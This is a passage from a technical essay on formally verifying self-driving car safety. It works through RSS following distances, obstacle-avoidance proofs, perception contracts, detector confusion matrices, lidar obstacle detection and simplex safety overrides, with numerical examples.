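- lead car, while braking: u² / (2·b_lead)

The car behind has to stop before it reaches the place where the lead car stops. The gap must therefore be at least

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2·b_own) − u² / (2·b_lead)

or zero if this comes out negative. It is enough to compare the stopping places because RSS assumes that the lead car brakes harder. Once the car behind is the faster of the two, it stays faster until both have stopped, so the gap keeps shrinking until then.

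Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 metres per second squared, b_own is 4 and b_lead is 8. The car behind covers 10.25 metres in the response time and reaches 21 metres per second. It then needs 55.1 metres to stop, for a total of 65.4 metres. The lead car stops after 25 metres, so the safe gap is about 40.4 metres.

The proof for a whole journey is by induction. Whenever the gap falls below d, the car must respond as described until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Each dangerous stretch begins at a gap of d, and the response avoids a collision from there. The next stretch can begin only after the gap has been safe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a version of the proof for movement along the lane in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems. The paper also translates the verified model into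 Python code while preserving the proof.

The RSS paper explicitly assumes that its planner has "an utopic sensing state, that faithfully represents the world around us", and deals with sensing errors separately.

### What the object ahead is taken to be

The formula contains no words such as "car" or "pedestrian", but someone has to supply u and b_lead. Here is the required gap for four descriptions of the object ahead. The truck's limit of 5 is invented for the example.

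| Object ahead | u (m/s) | b_lead (m/s²) | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 20 | 8 | 40.4 m |
| Heavy truck | 20 | 5 | 25.4 m |
| Vehicle that could stop instantly | 20 | no limit | 65.4 m |
| Stationary object | 0 | – | 65.4 m |

Sensors can measure u without identifying the object, but an error is still serious. If the perception function reports a parked car as moving at 20 metres per second and corrects the error only when the gap is 40.4 metres, the car behind can still hit it at about 14 metres per second.

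No sensor can measure b_lead, the lead vehicle's maximum braking, before that vehicle brakes, so the planner has to infer it from the kind of vehicle. If the perception function labels a car "truck", the planner accepts a gap of 25.4 metres. When the lead car then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the car behind can hit it at about 11 metres per second, even though every position and speed was correct. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* acknowledges that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed. An unlimited b_lead would avoid the problem, but the planner would have to treat every moving car as if it were standing still, which the paper describes as incompatible with normal traffic. The paper proposes that regulators choose the values.

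IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, specifies which assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users a safety model must include, such as how hard a vehicle ahead may brake or how fast a pedestrian may move. It does not set numerical values for them. Since the assumptions differ between vehicles and pedestrians, a planner that follows the standard needs to know which kind each road user is.

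RSS itself treats pedestrians with the same formulas and different parameters. A person standing in a residential street gets a response time of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration and braking of 2 metres per second squared. They could move 0.25 metres before responding and another 0.25 metres while stopping, so the car must be able to stop outside a circle of half a metre around them. (For someone running at 10 kilometres per hour, the paper gives a distance of roughly 15 metres, but the same parameters give about 5.)

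RSS also needs priority rules for pedestrians. On a residential street, they have priority over cars. At a crossing with a red light for pedestrians, the car may proceed as if someone on the pavement will stay there. If the person steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS. Applying these rules requires identifying the figure as a pedestrian, the type of street and which light is red. The proof assumes that all three perceptual judgements are correct.

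### Obstacle avoidance in differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic is a logic for programs that control moving things. It combines ordinary commands, such as "set the acceleration to A", with differential equations for the motion that follows. The formula [α]φ means that φ is true in every state that the program α can reach. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, use it to verify a car on a straight road with a stationary obstacle. The car's position is p, its speed is v and the obstacle's position is o. The car can accelerate at A or brake at B, a disturbance can change either by up to D, and the car decides again at least every T seconds. In simplified form, the theorem is

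o − p > v² / (2(B − D)) → [(accelerate or brake; move)*] p < o

The asterisk means "repeated any number of times". If the car starts far enough away, it never reaches the obstacle.

With v = 20, B = 10 and D = 2, the car must start more than 25 metres away. It may accelerate only if it could still stop in time after accelerating for T seconds. With A = 2 and T = 0.1, it needs a little over 28 metres to do this.

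In this formula, o is a number. Suppose the perception function places the obstacle 28.1 metres ahead when it is 25.1 metres ahead. The car accelerates for a tenth of a second, as the rule permits, and under the worst disturbance it then hits the obstacle at almost 7 metres per second. If engineers know that the error never exceeds 3 metres, they can make the car safe again by subtracting 3 metres from every measured distance.

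Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, prove safety with bounded errors of this kind in position, speed and the robot's actuators. They also work in two dimensions and allow obstacles to move however they like, up to a maximum speed. "No collisions" is then too much to ask, because an obstacle can run into a robot that has stopped in a corner. They distinguish four properties:

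| Property | What the robot guarantees | What engineers must know |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never hits a stationary obstacle | Where the obstacles are |
| Passive safety | It has stopped before any collision happens | Also the obstacles' top speed |
| Passive friendly safety | It also leaves obstacles enough room to stop | Also their braking power and reaction time |
| Passive orientation safety | It avoids causing collisions in the part of its surroundings for which it is responsible, such as the front and sides | Also which part that is |

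The proofs hold for any value of the obstacles' top speed, so they don't depend on a class label, but someone has to pick a value before the robot can use them. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared stops within one second and 1 metre. If obstacles walk at 1.5 metres per second, it must start braking when one is 2.5 metres away, ignoring its reaction time. If they may run at 4 metres per second, it needs 5 metres. Engineers can use the higher value for every obstacle, which makes the robot stop more often, or let a classifier choose the value.

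Mitsch and colleagues write that formal verification "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic", so they add monitors that check the model while the robot runs. Fulton and Platzer derive a monitor for their car that checks, among other things, whether o has stayed the same and whether p and v have changed as the equations predict. This monitor can detect that an obstacle has moved, but if the perception function places an obstacle 3 metres too far away in every reading, the monitor cannot detect the error because it has no other source for o.

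### Reachable sets

In online verification, the car checks each planned movement while it drives, whereas a proof completed before the car leaves the factory covers the situations that engineers thought of. *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023) describes one such online method, which estimates every area that the car and other road users could occupy. Christian Pek, Matthias Althoff and colleagues published a version for city traffic in 2020. The car follows a planned trajectory only if the trajectory avoids every area that others could legally reach and a safe fallback manoeuvre remains available.

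A reachable set is easy to compute in one dimension. Suppose the rear of the car ahead is 40 metres away, give or take 1 metre, and its speed is 20 metres per second, give or take 0.5. It may brake at up to 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at up to 2. One second later, the reachable set for its rear runs from 39 + 19.5 − 4 = 54.5 metres to 41 + 20.5 + 1 = 62.5 metres from the starting point. A trajectory that keeps the front of the planner's own car short of 54.5 metres at that moment avoids every position in this set. The planner repeats the calculation for the other moments of the trajectory.

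This calculation included measurement error from the start, as a "give or take" margin, so the error needed no separate theorem. The calculation also depends on the class of the road user, through the limits on braking and acceleration and through traffic law. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) explains that Althoff and colleagues leave out behaviour for which the other party alone would be to blame. This keeps the sets small enough to drive between. But blame depends on whether the road user is a pedestrian or a car, and on who has the right of way.

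### Wrong position, wrong class, missed and invented objects

All three approaches respond to sensing errors in much the same way:

| Error | Effect on the collision proof |
|---|---|
| Wrong position or speed | Harmless if the error has a known bound and the planner allows for it |
| Wrong class | Harmless if the behaviour assumed for the wrong class includes whatever the real road user does |
| Missed object | The proof does not cover that object |
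| Invented object | The proof still holds for real obstacles ahead, but the car may brake for nothing or find no permitted path |

Even a small error in another vehicle's perceived position can affect whether a car has to brake, depending on the error's direction. In an example from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a stopped vehicle is 150 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 metres per second. An error of 5 metres is only about 3% of the distance, but a sideways error of that size can make a vehicle on the roadside appear to be in the car's lane. The car then has to brake at 3 metres per second squared. The paper therefore recommends measuring sideways errors in lane widths.

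Misclassifying an object is sometimes harmless. For example, a planner that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may allow for faster movement by the person than necessary. But if it mistakes a pedestrian at the kerb for a lamp post, it assumes the person will stay still, much as Uber's software did in Tempe with objects labelled "other".

Missed objects are the worst case because a planner can't add a safety margin, such as 3 metres, to a distance it doesn't have. Falsely detecting an object mostly makes the ride less comfortable, although the RSS paper notes that braking hard for a "ghost" at high speed is dangerous when another car is close behind.

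### Three sensing systems and a vote

RSS handles missed and invented objects by redundancy. The car has three sensing systems, for instance based on camera, radar and lidar, and each decides whether the situation is dangerous. The majority wins. Suppose each system misses a danger with probability at most p per hour and raises a false alarm with probability at most p. Suppose also that any two systems make the same kind of mistake together with probability at most c·p². If their errors are independent, c is 1. The probability that the majority makes either mistake is then at most

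6·c·p²

The factor of 6 comes from three pairs of systems and two kinds of mistake. The paper aims for one such error in a billion hours. If p is 1 in 100,000 and c is 1, the bound is 0.6 in a billion, and engineers can test each system on about 100,000 hours of driving instead of a billion.

The reduction in test driving depends on c. With c = 10, the bound is 6 in a billion, which misses the target. If two systems always failed together, c would be 100,000 and the vote would not help. The paper argues for a small c by comparing how sensors fail. Radar works in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal, and in fog a camera tends to miss objects while lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there. The argument is plausible for weather, but all three systems might misjudge a figure that none of their designers thought of. To measure c directly, engineers would have to observe joint failures.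 At the intended rate, each pair fails together about once in ten billion hours, so measuring c would take far more driving than the method was supposed to save.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract limits how far the output of perception may differ from the true state. Engineers prove that the controller is safe for every output within that limit. The computer scientist Sayan Mitra and his collaborators developed the idea, and in 2023 he and colleagues applied it to a vehicle that tracks its lane by camera and to a farm robot that follows crop rows.

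The car's following distance shows how such a proof works. Suppose the contract limits the error in the measured gap to 2 metres and the error in the lead car's measured speed to 1 metre per second. If the measured speed is 20, the true speed could be 19, and the lead car would then stop after 22.6 metres instead of 25. The true gap therefore has to be at least 42.8 metres, and since the measured gap could be 2 metres too large, the planner must keep the measured gap at 44.8 metres or more. That is 4.4 metres more than it would need with exact measurements, but the proof then holds for every combination of errors within the limits.

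*Verse*, a recent tool from Mitra's group, automates this reasoning for several vehicles or drones at once, though Li, Braught and colleagues (2026) don't present it as a perception contract. Vehicles in Verse observe each other only through sensors, and if a sensor has bounded noise, the tool considers every reading the noise could produce. Suppose a car changes lane when it measures less than 10 metres to the vehicle ahead, and the noise is at most 1 metre. At a true distance of 10.5 metres, the car may or may not change lane, so Verse follows both possibilities. It checks the safety requirement at each step of the resulting tree. The largest case highlighted in the paper, with 7 agents and 37 modes (kinds of manoeuvre), took 90 seconds on an ordinary laptop.

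These proofs assume a limit on the noise, and engineers still have to show that the perception function respects it. Proving this for a camera would again require a faithful model of rendering, so in practice they test. They can drive past objects at surveyed positions and compare the measurements. If 30,000 independent images contain no violation, they can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 1 in 10,000. At ten images a second, that still allows one violation every 17 minutes, and the figure applies only to roads and weather like those in the test. Although the proof about the controller is certain, it depends on the noise limit, which has only been tested statistically, so the result for the whole car is also a statistical estimate.

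Bounded noise also doesn't cover missed objects, because it can shift the reported position of the vehicle ahead by a metre but can't remove that vehicle from the list. To cover them, the contract needs a further clause, such as "perception reports every vehicle within 50 metres", and that clause again depends on what counts as a vehicle.

### From a confusion matrix to a probability

A confusion matrix counts how often a detector gives each label to objects of each true class. In *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter of a Caltech thesis that builds on work with Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn and Richard Murray, Badithela uses these counts to calculate how likely a car is to meet a temporal logic requirement, given how often its detector mislabels objects.

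In the example, a car approaches a crosswalk along a row of cells, each 1 metre long. If a pedestrian is there, the car must stop in the last cell before the crosswalk. If there is only an obstacle or nothing, it must not stop there, and it must never stop earlier. The first requirement is roughly

G(pedestrian → (in last cell → speed = 0))

At each step the detector outputs "pedestrian", "obstacle" or "empty", and the controller sets the speed accordingly. The matrix gives the probability of each output, and therefore of each change in the car's position and speed. These changes form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one and on chance. Existing tools can then calculate the probability that the car meets the requirement.

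The counts come from running PointPillars, a lidar detector, on the nuScenes collection of street scenes. Of 23,500 pedestrians, it labelled 14,884 (63%) correctly and 650 (3%) as obstacles, and missed 7,966 (34%). Even within 10 metres, it missed 34%. Some of the pedestrians recorded as missed may have been detected in the wrong position or orientation, since the matrix counts a detection only if both match the label well enough.

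The effect on the car depends on the controller. Suppose the car gets three looks at a pedestrian. If it must recognise the person all three times to stop correctly, it succeeds with probability 0.63³, or about 25%. If one recognition is enough, the probability is about 95%. Both calculations assume, as the Markov chain does, that the looks are independent. But errors can persist from frame to frame, for example when a parked van hides the person. If all three looks succeed or fail together, the 95% falls to 63%, so the chain can make a car look much safer than it is.

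Badithela also points out that detecting one pedestrian in a group is enough for a planner. When results are counted by 10-metre distance band instead of by person, the detector reported a pedestrian in about 75% of the bands that contained any. But by this measure, the detector succeeds in a band even if it finds someone behind the car and misses the person in front. When the bands are divided into patches about as wide as a car, the rate drops to 63% again. How dangerous the detector appears therefore depends partly on whether the matrix is computed by person, band or patch.

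A more sensitive detector isn't always better, because it makes the car stop more often for obstacles, which violates the other half of the specification.

The method can also run backwards, from a requirement on the car to a contract for the detector. In one case the car must behave correctly towards a pedestrian with a probability of at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance to the crosswalk, from 1 to 10 units. The analysis of the controller guarantees a probability of at least 1.58·TP − 0.622, where TP is the share of pedestrians the detector recognises. Combining the two gives

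TP ≥ 1.02 − 0.063·d

and in any case at least 0.6. At a distance of 1, the detector must recognise about 96% of pedestrians, and at a distance of 5 about 71%. A detector that finds 63% would meet this contract only beyond a distance of about 6. The contract is also less strict than it looks, since at a distance of 10 the required probability for the car is zero.

Badithela notes that the analysis assumes the environment doesn't move, the car locates objects perfectly, and nothing tracks them from one frame to the next. The resulting probabilities are far below the 0.999999 or more that safety engineers often expect, though she expects tracking and better detectors to raise them. In her simulations, the probability came close to 1 when the detector recognised more than 99% of pedestrians.

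A detector can have high average accuracy and still fail on an entire group of people. If 1% of the pedestrians in the test data use wheelchairs and the detector misses all of them, it can still recognise 99% of pedestrians overall. Engineers can give wheelchair users their own column in the matrix, but only after someone has thought of them as a separate group.

### Why class labels have no error bound

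A bound on distance error works because a small error has small, calculable consequences. If an object may be 2 metres closer than measured, the planner can leave 2 metres more room. Labels have no such scale of error. If the error is defined as 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, a contract that allows only errors below 1 requires a perfect classifier, and one that allows an error of 1 permits any label.

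Engineers can get some of the benefit of a bound by comparing what the planner assumes for each label. If the model for cyclists permits every movement that the model for pedestrians permits, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist is safe. The contract would then require that the assumed movements always include the real ones. This works for speed and braking, which are numerical, but less well for priority, because the rules for giving way to pedestrians and to cyclists may require different actions from the car.

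Perception could also report a set of labels, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", instead of a single label. The review by Zheng and colleagues describes planners that could use such a set. They plan a branch for each remaining possibility, and all the branches start with the same stretch, so the car doesn't have to commit until it knows more. The set is similar to "give or take 2 metres", since a larger set is safer but requires the car to leave more room. Under this contract, the set must always contain the true label.

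That contract is harder to test than a distance. Engineers can use surveying equipment to measure any object's position to within centimetres. To check whether the set contains the true label, they have to ask people what the object is, and a rider with one leg over the saddle may not have a true label.

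## Safety requirements about occupied space instead of object classes

A car that never touches anything never hits a pedestrian, whether or not anyone can define the word. A class-agnostic requirement makes use of this. It concerns occupied space or distance and does not depend on what kind of object is there. In place of G(Ped → Brake), an engineer can write

G(Car ∩ Occ = ∅)

Car is the set of points that the car's body occupies at a given moment. Occ is the set of points that anything else occupies, apart from the road surface. The formula is true if the two sets never share a point. The emergency-braking formula of Seshia and colleagues also doesn't depend on object classes, since it requires a moving car to stay a minimum distance from every object.

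### A stronger requirement that is easier to write

Salay and Czarnecki compare two requirements. No one can completely specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", but they think engineers could precisely specify "detect obstacles within 10 meters" and program it using lidar or radar. The obstacle requirement is the stronger one, because pedestrians are obstacles too. To conclude that it protects pedestrians, a proof needs only one premise about them:

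Ped(x) → x takes up space

People can accept this without a definition of Ped. It is a necessary condition, like being under 8 feet tall, but the height condition has exceptions, such as Robert Wadlow, and this one has none.

They base a design pattern called a safety envelope on this idea. A conventionally programmed component enforces the obstacle requirement, while a learned component improves the driving within those limits. Safety depends only on the programmed component. The pattern doesn't work if a collision is unavoidable and the car must hit one of two obstacles, because it then matters which one is a person.

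Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, give a mathematical version of the argument. A car at position x has to avoid the areas O₁ to O_M that M obstacles occupy. Checking the areas one by one gives the same answer as checking them together:

x ∉ O₁ and … and x ∉ O_M if and only if x ∉ O₁ ∪ … ∪ O_M

Once the areas are known, the right side doesn't require knowing where one obstacle ends and the next begins, or what each one is. But if the obstacles move, the car also has to predict where the areas will be.

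Engineers can even write such a requirement over raw input. In *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology* (2026), a robot has 36 lidar distances. It may take an action only if a disc around its predicted position fits inside the area that the beams have found empty. In simplified form, the condition is

d(φ) ≥ d_outer, for every direction φ that the disc covers

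where d(φ) is the measured distance and d_outer is the distance to the far edge of the disc. A person can read and check this formula, which is what nobody has managed for Ped. But if the 36 beams cover a full circle, they are 10 degrees apart, and at 2 metres a chair leg fits easily into the 35 cm between them. The formula would then be true although the disc contains a chair leg.

### Separating obstacles from the road

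*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* examines when a lidar is certain to register an obstacle by analysing Depth Clustering, an existing algorithm with no learned parts. The algorithm first separates points on the road from points on obstacles. It works upward through each vertical column of beams, starting with the lowest, which it assumes has hit the road, and calculates the slope between each pair of neighbouring points. On a flat road the slope is zero. If the slope changes by more than a threshold (10 degrees in the tests), the algorithm labels the upper point and everything above it in that column as an obstacle.

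Bansal and colleagues prove that this step always detects a vertical surface on a flat road if two neighbouring beams hit it. The line from the last road point to the lower of the two hits has some slope s, and the line between the two hits has a slope of 90 degrees. Because the road is flat, the slope changes first by s and then by 90 − s. These changes add up to 90 degrees, so at least one of them is 45 degrees or more. They also prove results for sloping surfaces, objects raised off the ground, hills and bounded measurement noise. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the model to air taxis.

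Small objects may not receive two beams. Beams 0.2 degrees apart are about 17 cm apart at 50 metres, since 50 × tan 0.2° ≈ 0.17. If the lidar is 2 metres above the road, a beam pointing 2.3 degrees downward reaches the road at 49.8 metres, and the next beam up, at 2.1 degrees, is still 16.7 cm above the road at 50 metres. An object 16 cm high can lie there without reflecting either beam. The lidar in the earlier examples has beams 0.4 degrees apart vertically, which leaves a gap of 35 cm at 50 metres, enough to miss a person lying flat.

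A beam can also hit an object without the algorithm detecting it. Suppose the two beams point 2.4 and 2.2 degrees downward. The lower one reaches the road at 47.7 metres, and the upper one hits a 10 cm high block at 50 metres, 8 cm above the road. The line between the two points rises 8 cm over 2.3 metres, a slope of about 2 degrees, so the algorithm mistakes the block for road. With the beams in the worst position, an object at 50 metres has to be about 32 cm high for the algorithm to be certain to detect it.

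The theorem has three further conditions:

- Every beam that hits something solid must return a measurable signal. Fog, rain, smoke and dust can prevent this, and so can very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces.
- The object must be wide enough. For the lidar on Waymo's cars, this means just under 18 cm at 75 metres.
- At least one beam must hit the road in front of the object. With the same lidar, objects closer than 6.7 metres need another sensor.

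This proves that the detector fires whenever an obstacle is present, a kind of claim nobody could prove for pedestrians. The proof is possible because an obstacle is now defined as a solid surface of a certain height, width and slope, all of which can be measured. An adult standing on the road in clear weather normally meets these conditions, so the proof covers that person without classifying them. But it covers only the separation of road from obstacles. Depth Clustering then groups the points and filters out noise, and an error in these later steps could still lose a real obstacle.

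Bansal and colleagues also tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's published recordings, in which annotators had drawn 98,224 boxes around obstacles. They excluded obstacles that were too close for the lidar or posed no risk of collision, which left 7,565. The algorithm detected 7,402 of these. They inspected the other 163 by hand and decided that none was a real miss. They attributed 153 to boxes that were too large or in the wrong place, and ten to the algorithm splitting one vehicle in two. Their explanations are plausible, but an independent check would be more convincing. An obstacle that the annotators never labelled, such as a plank, could not have counted as a miss, and the test didn't count false alarms.

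### Overriding the learned detector

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, use the algorithm to check a car's ordinary driving software, which they call the mission layer. In their tests this was Apollo 5.0, from the Chinese company Baidu. A separate safety layer runs two checks on each obstacle that Depth Clustering finds:

1. If the mission layer's list of objects already covers the obstacle, the safety layer does nothing.
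2. If the list doesn't cover it and the car could hit it before stopping, the safety layer brakes.

The guarantee is that the car never hits a stationary obstacle of at least a set height because the mission layer missed it. It holds only below the speed v at which

vL + v²/2a = D

Here L is the computing delay, a is the deceleration, and D is the distance at which detection is certain, minus a safety margin. In the simulation, the set height was 0.75 metres, a was 7.5 metres per second squared and L was 0.01 seconds. The limit came out at 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 kilometres per hour. (The longest computing times in the paper add up to 0.048 seconds, which would lower the limit to about 17.4.)

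The limit implies a D of only about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres. Its 32 beams were more than a degree apart on average, too sparse to guarantee detection of a 75 cm obstacle beyond that distance. Waymo's 64-beam lidar is certain to detect half-metre objects out to 75 metres, which would raise the limit to about 33 metres per second.

Bansal and colleagues ran about 2,400 simulations in which the car started 10 to 100 metres from a vehicle in its path, at 5 to 40 metres per second. In a third of the runs, they deleted the vehicle from the mission layer's list. Below the speed limit, these runs ended the same way as when the car braked from the start, which is the best possible response. Above the limit, there were more collisions than with immediate braking. Even immediate braking can't prevent every collision, because a car travelling at 15 metres per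 second needs 15 metres to stop and will hit a vehicle 10 metres ahead whatever its software does.

Bad weather reduces the limit. The paper's rule of thumb is that lidar range falls to a tenth of its clear-weather value in haze and a hundredth in dense fog. The simulated lidar would reach 10 metres in haze, so the limit would be about 12 metres per second. In dense fog it would reach 1 metre, but its lowest beam meets the road at 3.9 metres. No beam would return from the road, and the guarantee would not hold at any speed.

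The override also responds only when the mission layer misses an object. In the paper's example, a deer jumps in front of the car, and the safety layer brakes if the mission layer misses it. Once the mission layer detects the deer, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer, because hitting it might be better than swerving into traffic. Bansal and colleagues list the Tempe crash among their reasons for the design. But Uber's software had the woman on its list of objects for more than five seconds, under changing labels, so the safety layer would probably have found no missing object and would not have braked.

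*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the earlier design can only make the car stop and can drive much too cautiously even when the learned software makes no mistakes. In the new version, the safety layer first reports which limit the planned action would violate, so the mission layer can replan. The safety layer overrides the mission layer only if the new plan is also unsafe. It may also use lane boundaries from a neural network, under conditions on how one component's errors can spread to another. These boundaries help it decide which obstacles matter, but "lane boundary" is itself a perceptual concept.

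### Occupancy grids and learned occupancy

An occupancy grid divides the space around a robot into cells and stores the probability that each cell is occupied. Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes introduced the method in 1985 for robots with sonar. Suppose each cell starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and the program multiplies the odds by 7/3 each time a beam ends in the cell and by 3/7 each time a beam passes through it. After two beams end in a cell, its odds are 49 to 9, a probability of about 84%.

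Engineers can read this rule, test its numbers against the sensor and calculate the effects of its weaknesses. If five scans have found a cell empty and a pedestrian then steps into it, it takes five hits to bring the probability back to 50%. At ten scans a second, that is half a second, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres. Engineers can shorten this delay by limiting how low the odds may fall, but the grid then reacts more readily to false readings. The rule also treats readings as independent, so a cloud of steam that reflects three scans in a row counts as three separate pieces of evidence.

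Learned occupancy prediction uses a neural network to predict which cubes in the grid are occupied, often from camera images alone. Tesla presented such a network in 2022. A typical grid has 640,000 cubes with edges of 40 cm. Many of these networks also predict a class for each cube, but a planner can ignore the classes and use only whether each cube is occupied or free.

| Where the occupied cells come from | Needs object classes? | Can a person read the rule? |
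|---|---|---|
| Slopes between lidar points | no | yes |
| Occupancy grid with hand-written odds | no | yes |
| Learned occupancy prediction | no | no |

Learned occupancy prediction is class-agnostic, but it has the same semantic gap as a pedestrian detector because no one has written a formula for which pixel arrays show an occupied cube 30 metres ahead. The network may also mark a cube as empty when it contains something unlike the training data.

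The gap is less of a problem here because engineers can usually check whether space is occupied by measuring, as they can with distances. Researchers often score predictions by intersection over union (IoU), the number of cubes occupied in both the prediction and the labels, divided by the number occupied in either. If 100 cubes are occupied, the network reports 100 and 50 of them match, the IoU is 50/150, or 33%. On one widely used set of labels for the nuScenes street scenes, good camera-based methods from 2025 scored only about a third. This score understates how good they are for braking, because a wall predicted one cube too close counts as entirely wrong. A wall predicted one cube too far away gets the same score, although that error is more dangerous.

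### Steam, grass and potholes

Replacing "pedestrian" with "obstacle" avoids the semantic gap only if "obstacle" has a formula of its own. The obvious candidate is "anything that returns lidar points above the road surface". Here is how it does on five cases:

| Case | Lidar points above the road? | Should the car stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Steam from a manhole | often | not for the steam itself |
| Drifting plastic bag | yes | usually not |
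| Tall grass on a farm track | yes | only if something is hidden in it |
| Deep pothole | no | often |
| Overhanging branch | yes | if it is low and thick enough |

The formula gives a clear answer in each case, but often the wrong one. It flags steam, which people can walk through, and misses a hole that could break an axle. Requiring objects to be solid would exclude the steam, but lidar measures reflections rather than solidity, and a harmless plastic bag is solid too. People want the car to avoid anything that would cause harm if the car drove into it or over it. Whether something would cause harm depends on its weight, its stiffness and, for a cardboard box, what might be inside, and no one has a formula over raw input for these properties.

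Geometry can determine whether a car fits under a branch, but not whether it should stop for a few leaves that hang below its roof. Bansal and colleagues need an object's height only to determine whether the car fits underneath. The rover in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) is half a metre tall, and its safety monitor discards all lidar points above that height, so a branch at 60 cm is not an obstacle for it.

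"Obstacle" also has open texture. An engineer who rules on all five cases may still not have thought of a hovering delivery drone or a road covered in firefighting foam. Such cases matter less here than for "pedestrian", because a car using the measured definition usually errs toward stopping. The exceptions are holes, thin cables, glass and anything low enough to fit between the beams. Salay and Czarnecki are therefore right that engineers can specify obstacle detection precisely, as long as "obstacle" is defined by a measurable property. Deciding whether that property matches what people want the car to avoid still takes judgement.

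### Rules that empty space does not settle

Many traffic rules apply where nothing is in the way. When a traffic light turns red, the occupied space does not change, and the junction ahead may be empty. When a police officer raises a hand, what the car must do changes, but the only change in occupied space is the position of an arm. A car must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights even if the next lane is clear. The gaps between traffic cones are also free space, as in the Waymo incidents on Bay Area freeways. An engineer can write each rule in logic, such as G(Red → ¬Enter), but Red is another predicate without a formula over raw input.

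Predicting movement is also harder without classes. The Perception Simplex guarantee covers stationary obstacles and, trivially, those moving away from the car. Bansal and colleagues also argue that a car needn't detect an object completely hidden behind another, since avoiding the nearer one means avoiding both. That works for a car behind a wall, but not for a child about to run out from behind a parked van. As with the class "other", engineers have to assume a top speed for objects they haven't identified. A speed high enough for a motorcycle makes the car brake for people standing still on the pavement. Salay and Czarnecki note that knowing an object is a pedestrian helps a planner allow for sudden changes of direction that a rolling barrel wouldn't make.

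### Needless braking

A car can reduce needless braking by checking only the space it is about to occupy. In *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026) calculate the area that the car's body will sweep along its planned path and keep only the lidar points inside it. The shape of this area matters most on tight turns. Suppose a car is 1.8 metres wide, its front bumper is 3.7 metres ahead of the rear axle, and the middle of that axle follows a circle with a radius of 6 metres. The outer end of the axle stays within 6.9 metres of the centre, but the outer front corner swings out to 7.8 metres. A monitored strip as wide as the car would miss almost a metre of the swept area, while a much wider strip would make the car brake for kerbs and parked cars. In simulations with an obstacle at the outer edge of the path,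 the calculated area was the only one of three shapes that prevented every collision.

Pan and colleagues also require most signs of danger to persist over several scans before the car brakes. At ten scans a second, waiting for three scans delays braking by 0.2 seconds, or 4 metres at 20 metres per second. The requirement filters out brief noise but not steam that hangs over the road. *HALO* (2025), which describes a safety system for driverless racing cars, reports the same trade-off. With a low detection threshold, a car may swerve to avoid something that isn't there, and with a high one it may miss a rival and cut in too early.

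*Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) tests a system in which radar locates a possible obstacle and a camera only has to confirm that something is there. The car braked in all 33 sessions with a staged threat, but also in all three sessions without one. It also braked in 29 of 33 sessions of ordinary driving, and a manual review found a real obstacle in the car's path each time. Those 29 sessions count as correct under a class-agnostic rule, but the presence of an obstacle doesn't show that a careful driver would have braked.

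False alarms also affect safety indirectly, because engineers respond to them, as Uber did with the one-second braking delay in the Tempe car.

Defenders of the method can reply that even a narrow guarantee removes one class of failure, and that missed obstacles have killed people. Bansal and colleagues list a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, in which a Tesla using its driver-assistance system hit a stationary crash barrier at about 71 miles per hour (31.7 metres per second). The car had no lidar. If it had detected the barrier at 21 metres, the guaranteed distance in the simulation, and braked at 7.5 metres per second squared, it would still have hit the barrier at about 26 metres per second. With the same braking, it could have stopped if it had detected the barrier at 75 metres, the figure for Waymo's lidar.

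The reply is therefore strongest for slow vehicles, such as delivery robots and shuttles, and for cars with dense lidar in clear weather. Engineers can state in advance which stationary objects these vehicles will not hit, and anyone can check the statement by putting a box of the right size on the road. On a fast road with a sparse sensor, the guarantee requires either a speed limit that few passengers would accept or a minimum object height that excludes a person lying on the road.
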